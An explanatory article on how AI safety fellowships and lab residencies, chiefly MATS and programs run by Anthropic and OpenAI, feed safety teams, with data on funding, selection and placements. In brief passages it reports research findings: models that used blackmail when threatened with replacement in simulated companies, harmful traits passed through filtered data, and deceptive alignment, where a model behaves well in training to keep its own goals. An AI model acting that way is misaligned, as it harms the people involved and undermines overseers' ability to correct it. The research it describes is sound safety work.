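# How AI Safety Fellowships and Lab Residencies Lead to Jobs on Frontier Lab Safety Teams

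## What these programs are and why labs came to use them

AI safety fellowships and lab residencies are research posts, lasting a few months, in which an experienced researcher mentors someone new to the field. Many mentors work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some participants later take jobs on these labs' safety teams. The largest program is MATS, an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London that grew out of a part-time project by Stanford students. Anthropic also has its own fellowship, and OpenAI has a salaried residency and a newer safety fellowship.

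These programs train people for a young field. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The guide also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programs, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If that is roughly right, the 2026 fellows may outnumber everyone who worked in the field in 2025, and the safety teams of three companies are unlikely to hire them all.

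The public data on how many participants have reached those teams, and through which mentors, are much better for some programs than for others. Establishing how much the programs helped is harder than counting participants, because the programs choose people who already look promising. Those people might have reached Anthropic or DeepMind without a fellowship, perhaps a year later.

### What a lab safety team does

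A safety team is a group inside a lab that studies how models could cause harm and builds ways to prevent it. Anthropic lists the main lines of research in a posting for its fellowship. Scalable oversight means keeping models helpful and honest even when they surpass human intelligence and their supervisors can no longer simply check the answers. Researchers in adversarial robustness and control try to keep a system harmless when someone attacks it or when conditions are unfamiliar. Others build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw arises. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and AI welfare, a small area, is the study of whether the systems themselves might have interests that matter.

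Two projects that Anthropic credits to its fellows illustrate the daily work. In one, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. In the other, a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Harmful tendencies were transmitted the same way, even when the data was filtered. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same base model.

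Capabilities work mainly aims to make models more powerful. The standard example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. The distinction matters when counting safety placements, because the same program can lead to either kind of work. When OpenAI announced its residency, it presented three people from its earlier training schemes. Only Jonathan Ward, who was about to join the Alignment team, had a job on a safety team. Christine McLeavey managed the Multimodal team, and Christina Kim was a software engineer on the AppliedAI team.

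The line between safety work and product work is not always clear. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from only a handful of examples, and the method became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic uses to deploy some of its models. This is safety work by any ordinary standard, but it also helps a company release a stronger product. Sorting people by team will therefore be right in most cases, though arguably not all.

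### Three kinds of program

In an independent fellowship, a nonprofit recruits and pays the fellows while researchers from other organisations supervise them. MATS is the main example. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021), an online announcement, reported that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had been running a trial of "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" for six weeks. The second round, in summer 2022, had six mentors and aimed to help aspiring alignment researchers enter the field by pairing them with established ones. By its autumn 2026 round, MATS was advertising mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and its participants are called fellows instead of scholars.

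Under the current terms in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows join a stream, a group that works on one research agenda under one or more mentors. After the main program, they may apply for a funded extension of six or twelve months. The stipend, $1,600 a week for the winter 2027 round, is a private grant for independent research, so a fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic is not employed by Anthropic.

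When a lab runs its own fellowship, one company supervises the fellows but does not employ them. Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025, and told applicants that it would not officially employ them. In its August 2025 posting, Anthropic said the employer would be a third-party "talent partner". Fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, handles applications and runs the workspace there. More than 200 people have now taken part, though some may not be doing safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance".

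The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April follows much the same pattern. The first round runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, slightly under five months. Fellows are outside researchers who receive OpenAI mentors, a monthly stipend and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems. They may work at Constellation.

A residency, by contrast, is a fixed-term job. OpenAI's first residents started in April 2022 as salaried employees for six months. The residency replaced the Scholars and Fellows programs, which had relied more on a curriculum. Residents instead worked on active projects with OpenAI's own teams. The residency has never been specifically a safety program. In a more recent posting, OpenAI describes the aim as finding people who could make outsized contributions to "frontier AI research", which covers capabilities work at least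 as naturally as safety.

Residencies and fellowships now differ more in access than in pay. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) listed pay of $18,300 a month plus equity, and Anthropic's stipend for fellows starting in May and July 2026 was $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. A resident works inside a research team, while a fellow mostly uses tools that are also available to outsiders.

| Program | Start | Length | Host | Status of participants | Stated purpose |
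|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Trial in late 2021 | 10 weeks in autumn 2026, 12 weeks in winter 2027; extension of 6 or 12 months possible | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative at first; now MATS, an independent charity | Recipients of a private research grant | Bring new researchers into alignment; later, end a shortage of talent in AI safety and security |
| OpenAI Residency | April 2022 | 6 months | OpenAI | Salaried employees | Open a path to a full-time job for people from outside AI; later, find future leaders in AI research |
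| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 | 6 months at first; 2 plus a possible 4 in late 2025; 4 months in 2026 | Anthropic, with Constellation | Not Anthropic employees; in 2025 a third party employed them | Speed up AI safety research and foster research talent |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Just under 5 months | OpenAI, with workspace at Constellation | Outside researchers on a stipend | Support independent safety research and develop new talent |

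The programs also report their results as rates that are easy to confuse. A placement rate is the share of a program's alumni who work in a specified kind of job, which can be as broad as "any AI safety job" or as narrow as "a safety team at a frontier lab". A conversion rate is the share of fellows in a lab's own program who then join that lab full time. MATS is not run by a lab, so it has no conversion rate. An offer rate is the share of fellows who receive a full-time offer, including those who turn it down, so it should be at least as high as the conversion rate for the same group.

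### Effective altruism and the money behind the independent programs

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. They compare causes before choosing one, whereas most donors start with a cause they already care about. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability is how much difference additional money could make. Lead poisoning scores highly on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, it used to receive only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding, and blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the country's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric.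 The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the funder's beneficiaries, along with global health, animal rights and AI safety.

Risk from advanced AI looks both important and neglected. A catastrophe could affect everyone alive, and few people were working on the problem when Coefficient Giving began to fund it in 2015. Its staff also argue that competition leads companies to spend too little on safety, because a company gets the rewards of a more capable model at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on other people. The case is weaker on tractability, because nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a catastrophe the way doctors can measure lead in blood. Coefficient Giving concedes that where goals are this hard to measure, it relies more on judgment than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates. This difficulty may be part of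 why funders like what they call capacity-building, meaning programs that bring more people into a field, since they can at least count the people.

Coefficient Giving is the main funder of the independent programs, and has been almost from the start. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it supported MATS in April 2022 and then recommended $1,538,000 for the third cohort. *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records another $16.75 million for Constellation, partly for residencies and fellowships. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies on estimates from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder it lists, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million.

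MATS has become more dependent on Coefficient Giving as it has grown. The gifts listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to about $6.2 million in cash for 2024, roughly two thirds of it from Coefficient Giving. For 2025 they add up to $20.9 million, of which about $20 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The same page lists the labs only as donors of computing credits: an estimated $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. Those sums leave out the time lab employees spend mentoring, which is probably worth much more. Even so, a philanthropic funder pays nearly all the cash cost of a program from which the labs recruit.

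### Why the labs took part

When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it said that many capable engineers and researchers were interested in safety but did not know how to move into it, and that it wanted a broader pool of people. It had already tried the arrangement informally in the preceding year, when its researchers finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which appeared at top venues. Anthropic concluded that supporting newcomers sped up work on its own safety priorities. The fellows were therefore useful to the lab as researchers, whether or not it hired them.

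Hiring was nonetheless part of the plan by August 2025. In the posting for that round, the lab said it wanted people who would be interested in a full-time role, and that past collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". According to the posting, applicants spent about eight hours on tests, interviews and a take-home project. Mentors then had two to six months to watch each fellow do research.

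OpenAI's residency addressed a more general shortage. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said that many talented people wanted to contribute to AI but could not find an easy way in. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, discussed the residency in the context of a bidding war, with Meta and others offering researchers enormous pay packages. The first cohort started three years earlier, so the bidding war cannot be why the residency began, although training people is an obvious alternative to outbidding a rival for them.

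OpenAI may also have had a less flattering motive for announcing its Safety Fellowship, which was to counter bad publicity. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which worked on the dangers of very advanced systems. But arranging mentors, a partner organisation and a workspace takes more than a few hours, so the timing is evidence more about the announcement than about the program itself. Whatever the motive, outside researchers without access to internal systems could not take over the work of safety teams inside the company.

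## MATS: how it works and where its alumni went

The MATS pilot of late 2021 had five participants and no open applications. Ryan Kidd, one of the five, described how MATS began in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The founders, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, filled the pilot with nominees from an introductory AI safety course that the nonprofit BlueDot Impact now runs. Zhang soon left to help found the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop left not long after. Kidd joined the staff straight after the pilot, while still finishing a doctorate in physics. He and Christian Smith later made MATS a separate charity because it had outgrown the organisation that handled its money. Kidd became chief executive in 2026, after four years as co-executive director.

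### Growth and selectivity

The fourth round of MATS, in summer 2023, had 60 fellows working under 15 mentors, according to the program's review of that round (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). The summer 2025 round had 98 fellows, and the summer 2026 round had about 120. MATS had roughly 157 alumni after its first four rounds, 446 by January 2026, and 631 participants by September 2026, when it last updated the figure. Nearly 30% of all participants therefore joined in 2026, and it is too early to know where most of those newer participants will work.

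Part of MATS's recent growth comes from running the program more often. It held its first autumn round from September 28 to December 4, 2026, which brought it to three rounds a year. It also added two tracks in that round, one for people who want to found organisations and one for biosecurity. Neither track leads naturally to a lab safety team, so the number of people MATS prepares for the labs is probably growing more slowly than MATS itself.

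Applications grew faster than places. The figures in the table come from Rocket and colleagues for 2023, from Kidd for 2022 and 2025, and for 2026 from an unsigned analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The analysis appears to draw on MATS's internal records, though MATS has not put its name to it. The number of applications for summer 2025 comes from another part of the same work, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

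| Round | Applications | Taken | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 (pilot) | Nominees only | 5 | – |
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 for initial training, 60 for the research phase | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | 98 | 4.3% of those who began an application, about 7% of those who completed one |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

Among people who completed their applications, MATS was slightly more selective in 2026 than in 2025. The acceptance rates of 4.3% for 2025 and 5.7% for 2026 are not comparable, because the 2025 figure includes people who never finished applying. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all who applied for summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

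A lower acceptance rate does not necessarily mean better fellows. Kidd gave the 33% and 4.3% figures in a comment on the essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, replying to a critic who thought the typical participant had become worse over the last few rounds. The critic said that half of the participants could not explain at the end of a program why AI might threaten human survival, although they might well be better machine-learning researchers than their predecessors. Kidd thought this was wrong and said that mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had consistently risen. The critic was not persuaded. A program that attracts more people who want a prestigious, well-paid job will also reject more people, and mentors will give higher ratings if they mostly want machine-learning skill.

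Kidd conceded that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, but considered this good. On the ratings, the evidence from recent years favors the critic. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the unsigned analysis, mentors' average score for fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Ratings may have risen before that.

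Kidd and the critic agree that MATS increasingly selects people who are good at running experiments, and this matters more to the labs than the point on which they differ. Kidd calls these people "iterators", meaning researchers who extend an existing line of work instead of inventing a new one. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the people safety organisations want to hire are iterators, a judgment based on MATS's interviews with 31 research leads and hiring managers.

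### How a fellow gets in

Applications for the winter 2027 round of MATS were due by September 6, 2026. Applicants had to describe their background, write two longer answers, name two referees, take a 20-minute reasoning test and choose one or more of seven tracks. Most people choose the empirical track, which covers experiments on machine-learning models in areas such as interpretability, oversight and control. In summer 2026, 107 of the 126 people who received offers had listed it, though some had also listed others.

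Empirical applicants who passed this stage took one or two standard assessments, of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who did well could apply to particular streams and rank them, answering extra questions for each. In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams, often gave applicants a work test or an interview, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS matched the two sets of rankings and sent offers by mid-November. Each stream's mentors therefore have the decisive say, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind employees who mentor a stream choose whom they will supervise.

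The unsigned analysis contains a much more detailed account of the summer 2026 round, the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants. Language models also scored the remaining applications against a set of criteria. For the empirical track, the composite score was:

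composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The score for research skills depended partly on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. Directly relevant experience counted in full, neighbouring fields counted for 85% and distant ones for 60%. An excellent biologist with no background in machine learning could therefore score at most 0.30 of the 0.50 available for research. This is a sensible rule for a short program, but it favours people who have already done something close to safety research.

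According to the MATS selection analysis, 804 applicants remained after this scoring. Mentors invited 519 of them to a work test or interview, or otherwise seriously considered them, and ranked 189. Of those ranked, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

In earlier rounds MATS used a commercial coding test, CodeSignal, whose scores predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no correlation with the ratings mentors later gave them. The overview of the MATS analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. I would be a little more careful, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Most of them presumably did well on the test, and differences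 within such a narrow group are bound to predict less than differences among all applicants.

MATS learned little more from the rest of the application. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in the ratings, but some reflects information that mentors get only by supervising fellows for months, and that the best application process in the field apparently cannot supply.

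Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% have a doctorate. The oldest fellow in a recent round was between 55 and 60.

### What happens during the program

The winter 2027 fellows start on January 19. MATS gives each fellow a weekly stipend that totals $19,200 over the program, a computing budget of $24,000, and free housing, food and travel. The stipend and computing budget come to $43,200 per fellow, or about $5.2 million for a round the size of summer 2026. MATS probably spends much less than that on the two items, because fellows must justify their computing expenses and most use far less than the limit, according to Kidd, who said this when the limit was still $12,000.

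Mentors varied widely in how much they set the direction of the research. Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 fellows and found that about a quarter had complete control over their topic, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. Roughly half said their mentor discussed only the broad outlines of the project, while the other half had mentors who also discussed implementation details. Many mentors had only an hour or two a week to talk about technical work.

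Each fellow therefore also has a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps define the project, keeps it moving and deals with obstacles. In 2023 the equivalent staff offered coaching instead, and did not tell mentors what fellows said. According to Rocket and colleagues, they kept this confidential because a mentor's opinion decides whether a fellow can continue, which gives a struggling fellow good reason to hide any difficulties from the mentor. That reason is stronger when the mentor works at a lab the fellow wants to join. Fellows valued the coaching at $3,705 on average, but the median was only $750, so a few fellows must have found it very valuable.

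Halfway through the program, the 2023 fellows wrote a plan that named the AI risk they were worried about, explained how their research might reduce it, and set out a project. The plans counted towards admission to the extension, and many fellows reused parts of them in grant applications. At the end of the program, the fellows also gave ten-minute talks to each other and to researchers from the Berkeley safety community.

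### The extension

Ten or twelve weeks is rarely enough to finish a paper. In MATS's review of its April to July 2024 extension, almost all fellows said they had applied because their research was only starting to gain momentum. About three quarters went on to publish a paper, blog post or code. Many fellows therefore use the extension to produce work that employers can later read.

Admission to the MATS extension used to depend partly on outside funders. In 2023 and 2024, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and usually a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants after summer 2023 and 36 of 50 for the spring 2024 extension. It now says it accepts over 80% of fellows, and it reports that 75 of the 98 summer 2025 fellows (77%) continued.

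The extension has also grown, from about four months in 2024 to six or twelve now. A fellow who applied in September 2026 and stays for the full extension will finish in the spring of 2028, about 19 months after applying. Anyone looking at results from the most recent rounds has to allow for this delay, because a fellow still in the extension is doing AI safety research on a grant and shouldn't be counted as having found a job.

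### What the 2024 alumni survey found

The fullest public account of what happened to MATS alumni is a survey MATS ran in 2024. It covers the first four rounds, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 alumni, or 46%, responded. All of them had finished the main program at least several months earlier. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40%, and a doctorate for 20%.

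Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the combined figure of 78%. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities, although MATS later listed two more who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. The combined figure is a fair measure of how many respondents stayed in the field. For a study of jobs, the 49% is more useful because independent researchers mostly live on grants, although it still includes internships.

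Since MATS, 54% of the 72 respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details of what happened next, 64% accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, about 25 accepted a job, so at most roughly a third of all respondents reported taking a job this way. Some of the others did not need a job because they had gone back to a doctorate or founded an organisation.

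MATS also asked those who had got past the first round whether the program had helped. Only 8% said it had contributed nothing, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills. Another benefit, reported by 38%, was what MATS calls "legible career capital", or evidence of ability that an employer can easily check. Alumni also said that MATS had made them more likely to apply. One wrote that a workshop paper from the program had led directly to a job in alignment. Another was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic and work on model organisms.

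A later survey had similar results. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another part of the unsigned MATS analysis, covers 123 alumni who responded in the third quarter of 2025. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together received 75 mentions. Respondents volunteered for the survey and, according to the analysis, were probably more successful and more attached to MATS than the average alumnus.

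Of the 2024 respondents, 68% had published alignment research since starting MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field discusses its work. Of those asked about a publication, 78% thought that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with the weaker "possibly". Only 8% said that MATS had made the publication's quality "much higher".

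The alumni rated other fellows slightly above mentorship. 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. According to MATS, the most valuable mentors had more experience and more time, and several were safety researchers at large AI companies. About 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the program and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, but 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about.

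Some alumni also had complaints. One former engineer thought staying in their previous job might have been better for their engineering skills, because the technical problems there were harder. Another said MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community. A third had been applying for safety jobs for years, within some personal constraints, and found living on short-term grants too stressful. When MATS asked what would help now, 39% of alumni said job recommendations.

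### The fellows who wanted to join a frontier lab

Neither survey shows how many people tried and failed to join a frontier lab, but the review of the spring 2024 extension gives some idea. At the end of the extension, MATS asked fellows about their plans. About five months later, in December 2024, it surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows.

Of those 18, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some work related to it, and 17% had no job. Independent research was the most common occupation, at 33%, and 22% were studying for a doctorate. One person (6%) worked at a technical safety organisation, although elsewhere in the review MATS puts the share at established organisations at about 17%. One person had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research.

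Most of the fellows had been aiming for a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a lab and had done so, though several had tried. One person got a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety, and at least one who had hoped to join a lab was unemployed. Most fellows had already worried about their technical experience, and some noted that the top labs wanted three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Others could not easily get an American visa. Some wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

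This is the most discouraging evidence about MATS as a route into the labs, and it comes from MATS itself. But 18 people is a small sample, and five months is a short time. Kidd has estimated that hiring at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind takes three to six months, so some applications may still have been open. Some alumni also take much longer to reach a lab. Johannes Treutlein attended MATS in summer 2022, began a doctorate at Berkeley and joined Anthropic in 2024. The labs also have more places to fill now. In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year. The follow-up shows that in 2024 a fellow could do well at MATS, stay for the extension and still have poor odds of an immediate lab job, but it is weaker evidence about a fellow who finishes in 2026.

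### The 80% and 75% figures

MATS's later publicity relies on a single placement rate, and both the rate and the group it describes have changed over time.

| Date | Rate | Whom it covers | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 78% | 72 survey respondents from the first four rounds | A job or internship in alignment or control, or independent alignment research |
| Autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
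| January 2026 | 80% | All 446 fellows, as Kidd put it | "Permanent jobs in AI safety", including some researchers on grants |
| September 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |

The autumn 2025 version is the most carefully worded. In it, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active startups in those fields. MATS had had about 450 participants in total, and 98 of them had just finished the summer 2025 round, so the base can hardly have been larger than about 350. On that assumption, the 80% represents at most about 280 people and the 10% about 35. The founders are a notable success for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, has said that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the program. But the founders are not examples of the route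 into a lab, and they may even compete with the labs for staff.

By January 2026, MATS had dropped the careful wording and wrote in its announcement for the summer 2026 round that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd applied the same figure to all 446 fellows and called the jobs permanent, then immediately added that some of these people were independent researchers with grants. The 446 also included people who had finished the main program only a few months earlier, most of whom had gone on to the extension and could hardly have had permanent jobs yet.

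The current figure is lower, at 75%, possibly because MATS now counts everyone from before 2026, including the 2025 fellows, who have had less time to find work. If about 80% of the older alumni are still in the field, the rate for the newer ones must be somewhat below 75%. Alternatively, some of the older alumni may have left the field. MATS has not published figures for each round, so it is unclear which explanation is right or whether placement became worse.

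### How many went to the frontier labs

These rates don't show how many MATS alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, let alone on their safety teams. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked about this, MATS replied that alumni on lab safety teams had generally placed themselves under "alignment/control", along with everyone else doing that work. MATS also said it was tracing where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and employers are usually public, and would share the results separately.

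Since then, MATS has shared only a total that combines very different employers. According to the autumn 2025 announcement, more than 200 pre-2025 alumni worked at "Anthropic, GoogleDeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and more". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, RAND is a policy research institute, and the last three are independent organisations that study or test AI systems. The three frontier labs, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, might employ most of these alumni or only a small share. MATS's website lists dozens of employers but gives no numbers. There is no public count of MATS alumni at the frontier labs.

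The unsigned MATS analysis has a table showing the share of alumni at a "frontier lab" for each round, but its figures cannot be right. They are based on the 2025 survey and range from 50% to 100%. The 100% is for 18 people in the extension of the summer 2025 round, who had barely begun it when they answered, and 94% of the same people are also listed as working at an AI safety organisation. Perhaps some of them counted their mentor's employer as their own, or the analysis misclassified their answers.

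MATS quotes a small, hand-picked group of 13 alumni on its home page. Three work at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The others are mostly at nonprofits, at organisations they founded, or in government.

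## The lab mentors behind the placements, in MATS and Astra

All three of the Anthropic employees quoted on MATS's home page had mentors who now work at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger supervised Johannes Treutlein and Nina Panickssery, and Ethan Perez supervised Dan Valentine. Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but a few more careers are public. Six of the eight in the table come from that home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Another comes from *Wes Gurnee*, a short MATS profile, and the last from *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a 2025 call for applicants by Neel Nanda, a mentor at Google DeepMind.

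| Mentor | Mentor's lab | Alumnus | MATS round | First known employer after MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI at the time, later Anthropic | Johannes Treutlein | Summer 2022 | Anthropic, from 2024, after starting a doctorate |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Apollo Research, which he founded |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Timaeus, which he founded |
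| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | Anthropic |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | Dan Valentine | Summer 2023 | Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Wes Gurnee | Winter 2022–23 | Anthropic, after finishing a doctorate |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Joseph Bloom | Winter 2023–24 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Arthur Conmy | – | Google DeepMind |

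Five of the eight went to a frontier lab, and four of those five joined the company where their mentor now works. The exception is Gurnee, who went to Anthropic although his mentor, Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind. But Nanda used to work at Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours mentioned when interviewing him.

These examples show how some fellows reached lab jobs, but not how often fellows do, because organisations put their successes on testimonial pages and nobody publishes a list of the fellows whom Anthropic interviewed and turned down. MATS also tends to give an alumnus's current job, so Valentine or Bloom may have worked somewhere else between MATS and that job.

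Mentors at nonprofits also hire their fellows. Asya, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, describes a student named Adam who met Buck Shlegeris, the head of the nonprofit Redwood Research, at a retreat. Adam did MATS at Redwood, took time off from university to stay, and has worked there since. Labs may simply be hiring good people when they find them, as any small research group does.

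### Evan Hubinger

Hubinger was the first MATS mentor and, for a while, the only one. At the time, he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment long before the labs had safety teams. According to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), he provided all the mentoring in the trial of late 2021. Participants were paid for ten hours a week over six weeks. They worked through his reading list, and each then rewrote and extended one of the research posts he had selected. He judged the results and chose who would go on to two months of research, on problems from a list he had also written.

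SERI expected 10 to 15 posts from the trial, but Kidd counts only five participants in the pilot. If each person wrote one post, Hubinger may have turned down more people than he accepted.

The trial was for theorists. SERI used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments, which is nearly the opposite of what most lab mentors now want. Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and led work on model organisms. By 2024 he was open to projects ranging from "very empirical" to very theoretical.

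He still based much of his selection process on the trial. MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*, a description of his stream from around 2024, lists two required essays of 250 to 1,000 words. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well during training only to get through it with its own goals intact. Hubinger and his co-authors had explored the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and the first essay asked applicants to summarise the paper's main arguments without using any of its terminology. This is a good test because someone who has only memorised the vocabulary cannot pass it.

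For the second essay, applicants could choose one of three questions:

- Which argument in the paper is most likely to be wrong?
- Does most of the existential risk from AI come from inner alignment (whether the model learns the goal it was trained on), from outer alignment (whether that goal was the right one), or from neither?
- How might developers structure training to reduce inner alignment problems?

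There was also an optional puzzle on deceptive alignment, which Hubinger warned was difficult. Someone with no publications could do well on all of this, but they would have to know a particular literature that few computer science departments taught.

Hubinger mostly left fellows to work on their own, a style he called "low-touch," and he wanted people who could carry out a project fairly independently. He also warned that he would press them to explain clearly how their work made AI more likely to go well.

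Treutlein's career is the best documented example of where this could lead. As a fellow in summer 2022, he co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Hubinger as a lead author, and he later published a follow-up at a conference on uncertainty in AI. He now works on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. MATS's *AI Evaluations* lists Hubinger as the leader of the team that does this work, so Treutlein seems to have joined his former mentor's group, two years after they met. He describes MATS as a "matchmaker" between them and says that getting involved in Hubinger's projects would otherwise have been harder.

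Panickssery reached Anthropic more directly. In summer 2023 she worked on a way to steer Llama 2, an open language model, by adding a calculated pattern to its internal activity while it generates text. The resulting paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language technology. She joined Anthropic as a research scientist after MATS, and has since mentored several groups of fellows in MATS and in SPAR, a remote mentoring program.

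Hubinger's other two fellows in the table, Hobbhahn and Hoogland, had a mentor at Anthropic but did not go to work there. Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to do MATS in early 2023. According to Asya, he decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, helped to organise two conferences on the subject, and now runs Timaeus, which studies it.

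### Ethan Perez

Perez, who leads a research team at Anthropic, selected for quite different abilities. MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, which describes his stream as it stood around 2024, lists 12 required short questions, seven optional ones, and a coding test of up to 90 minutes. Several questions are practical, such as how many hours the applicant has programmed in each language. Perez wanted people who would enjoy spending 95% of their time on coding and experiments, and he advised anyone drawn to conceptual or mathematical work to apply to a different stream.

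Unusually, he also asked applicants to estimate the chance that they would want to keep working with him full time after the two months of MATS, and he considered only those who put it at 25% or higher. He expected the extra work to last another four to six months, until the project was finished. An accepted fellow could therefore spend up to eight months working with an Anthropic researcher, about twice the length of Anthropic's own fellowship in 2026.

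Perez offered new fellows several well-defined projects and matched them by interest, rather than having them choose their own topics, because he thought learning to execute a clear project was the first step into research. Someone who had already led two or more machine-learning projects could negotiate. Each project had two to four full-time researchers and usually a second, more hands-on adviser. Perez gave most of his feedback in weekly meetings.

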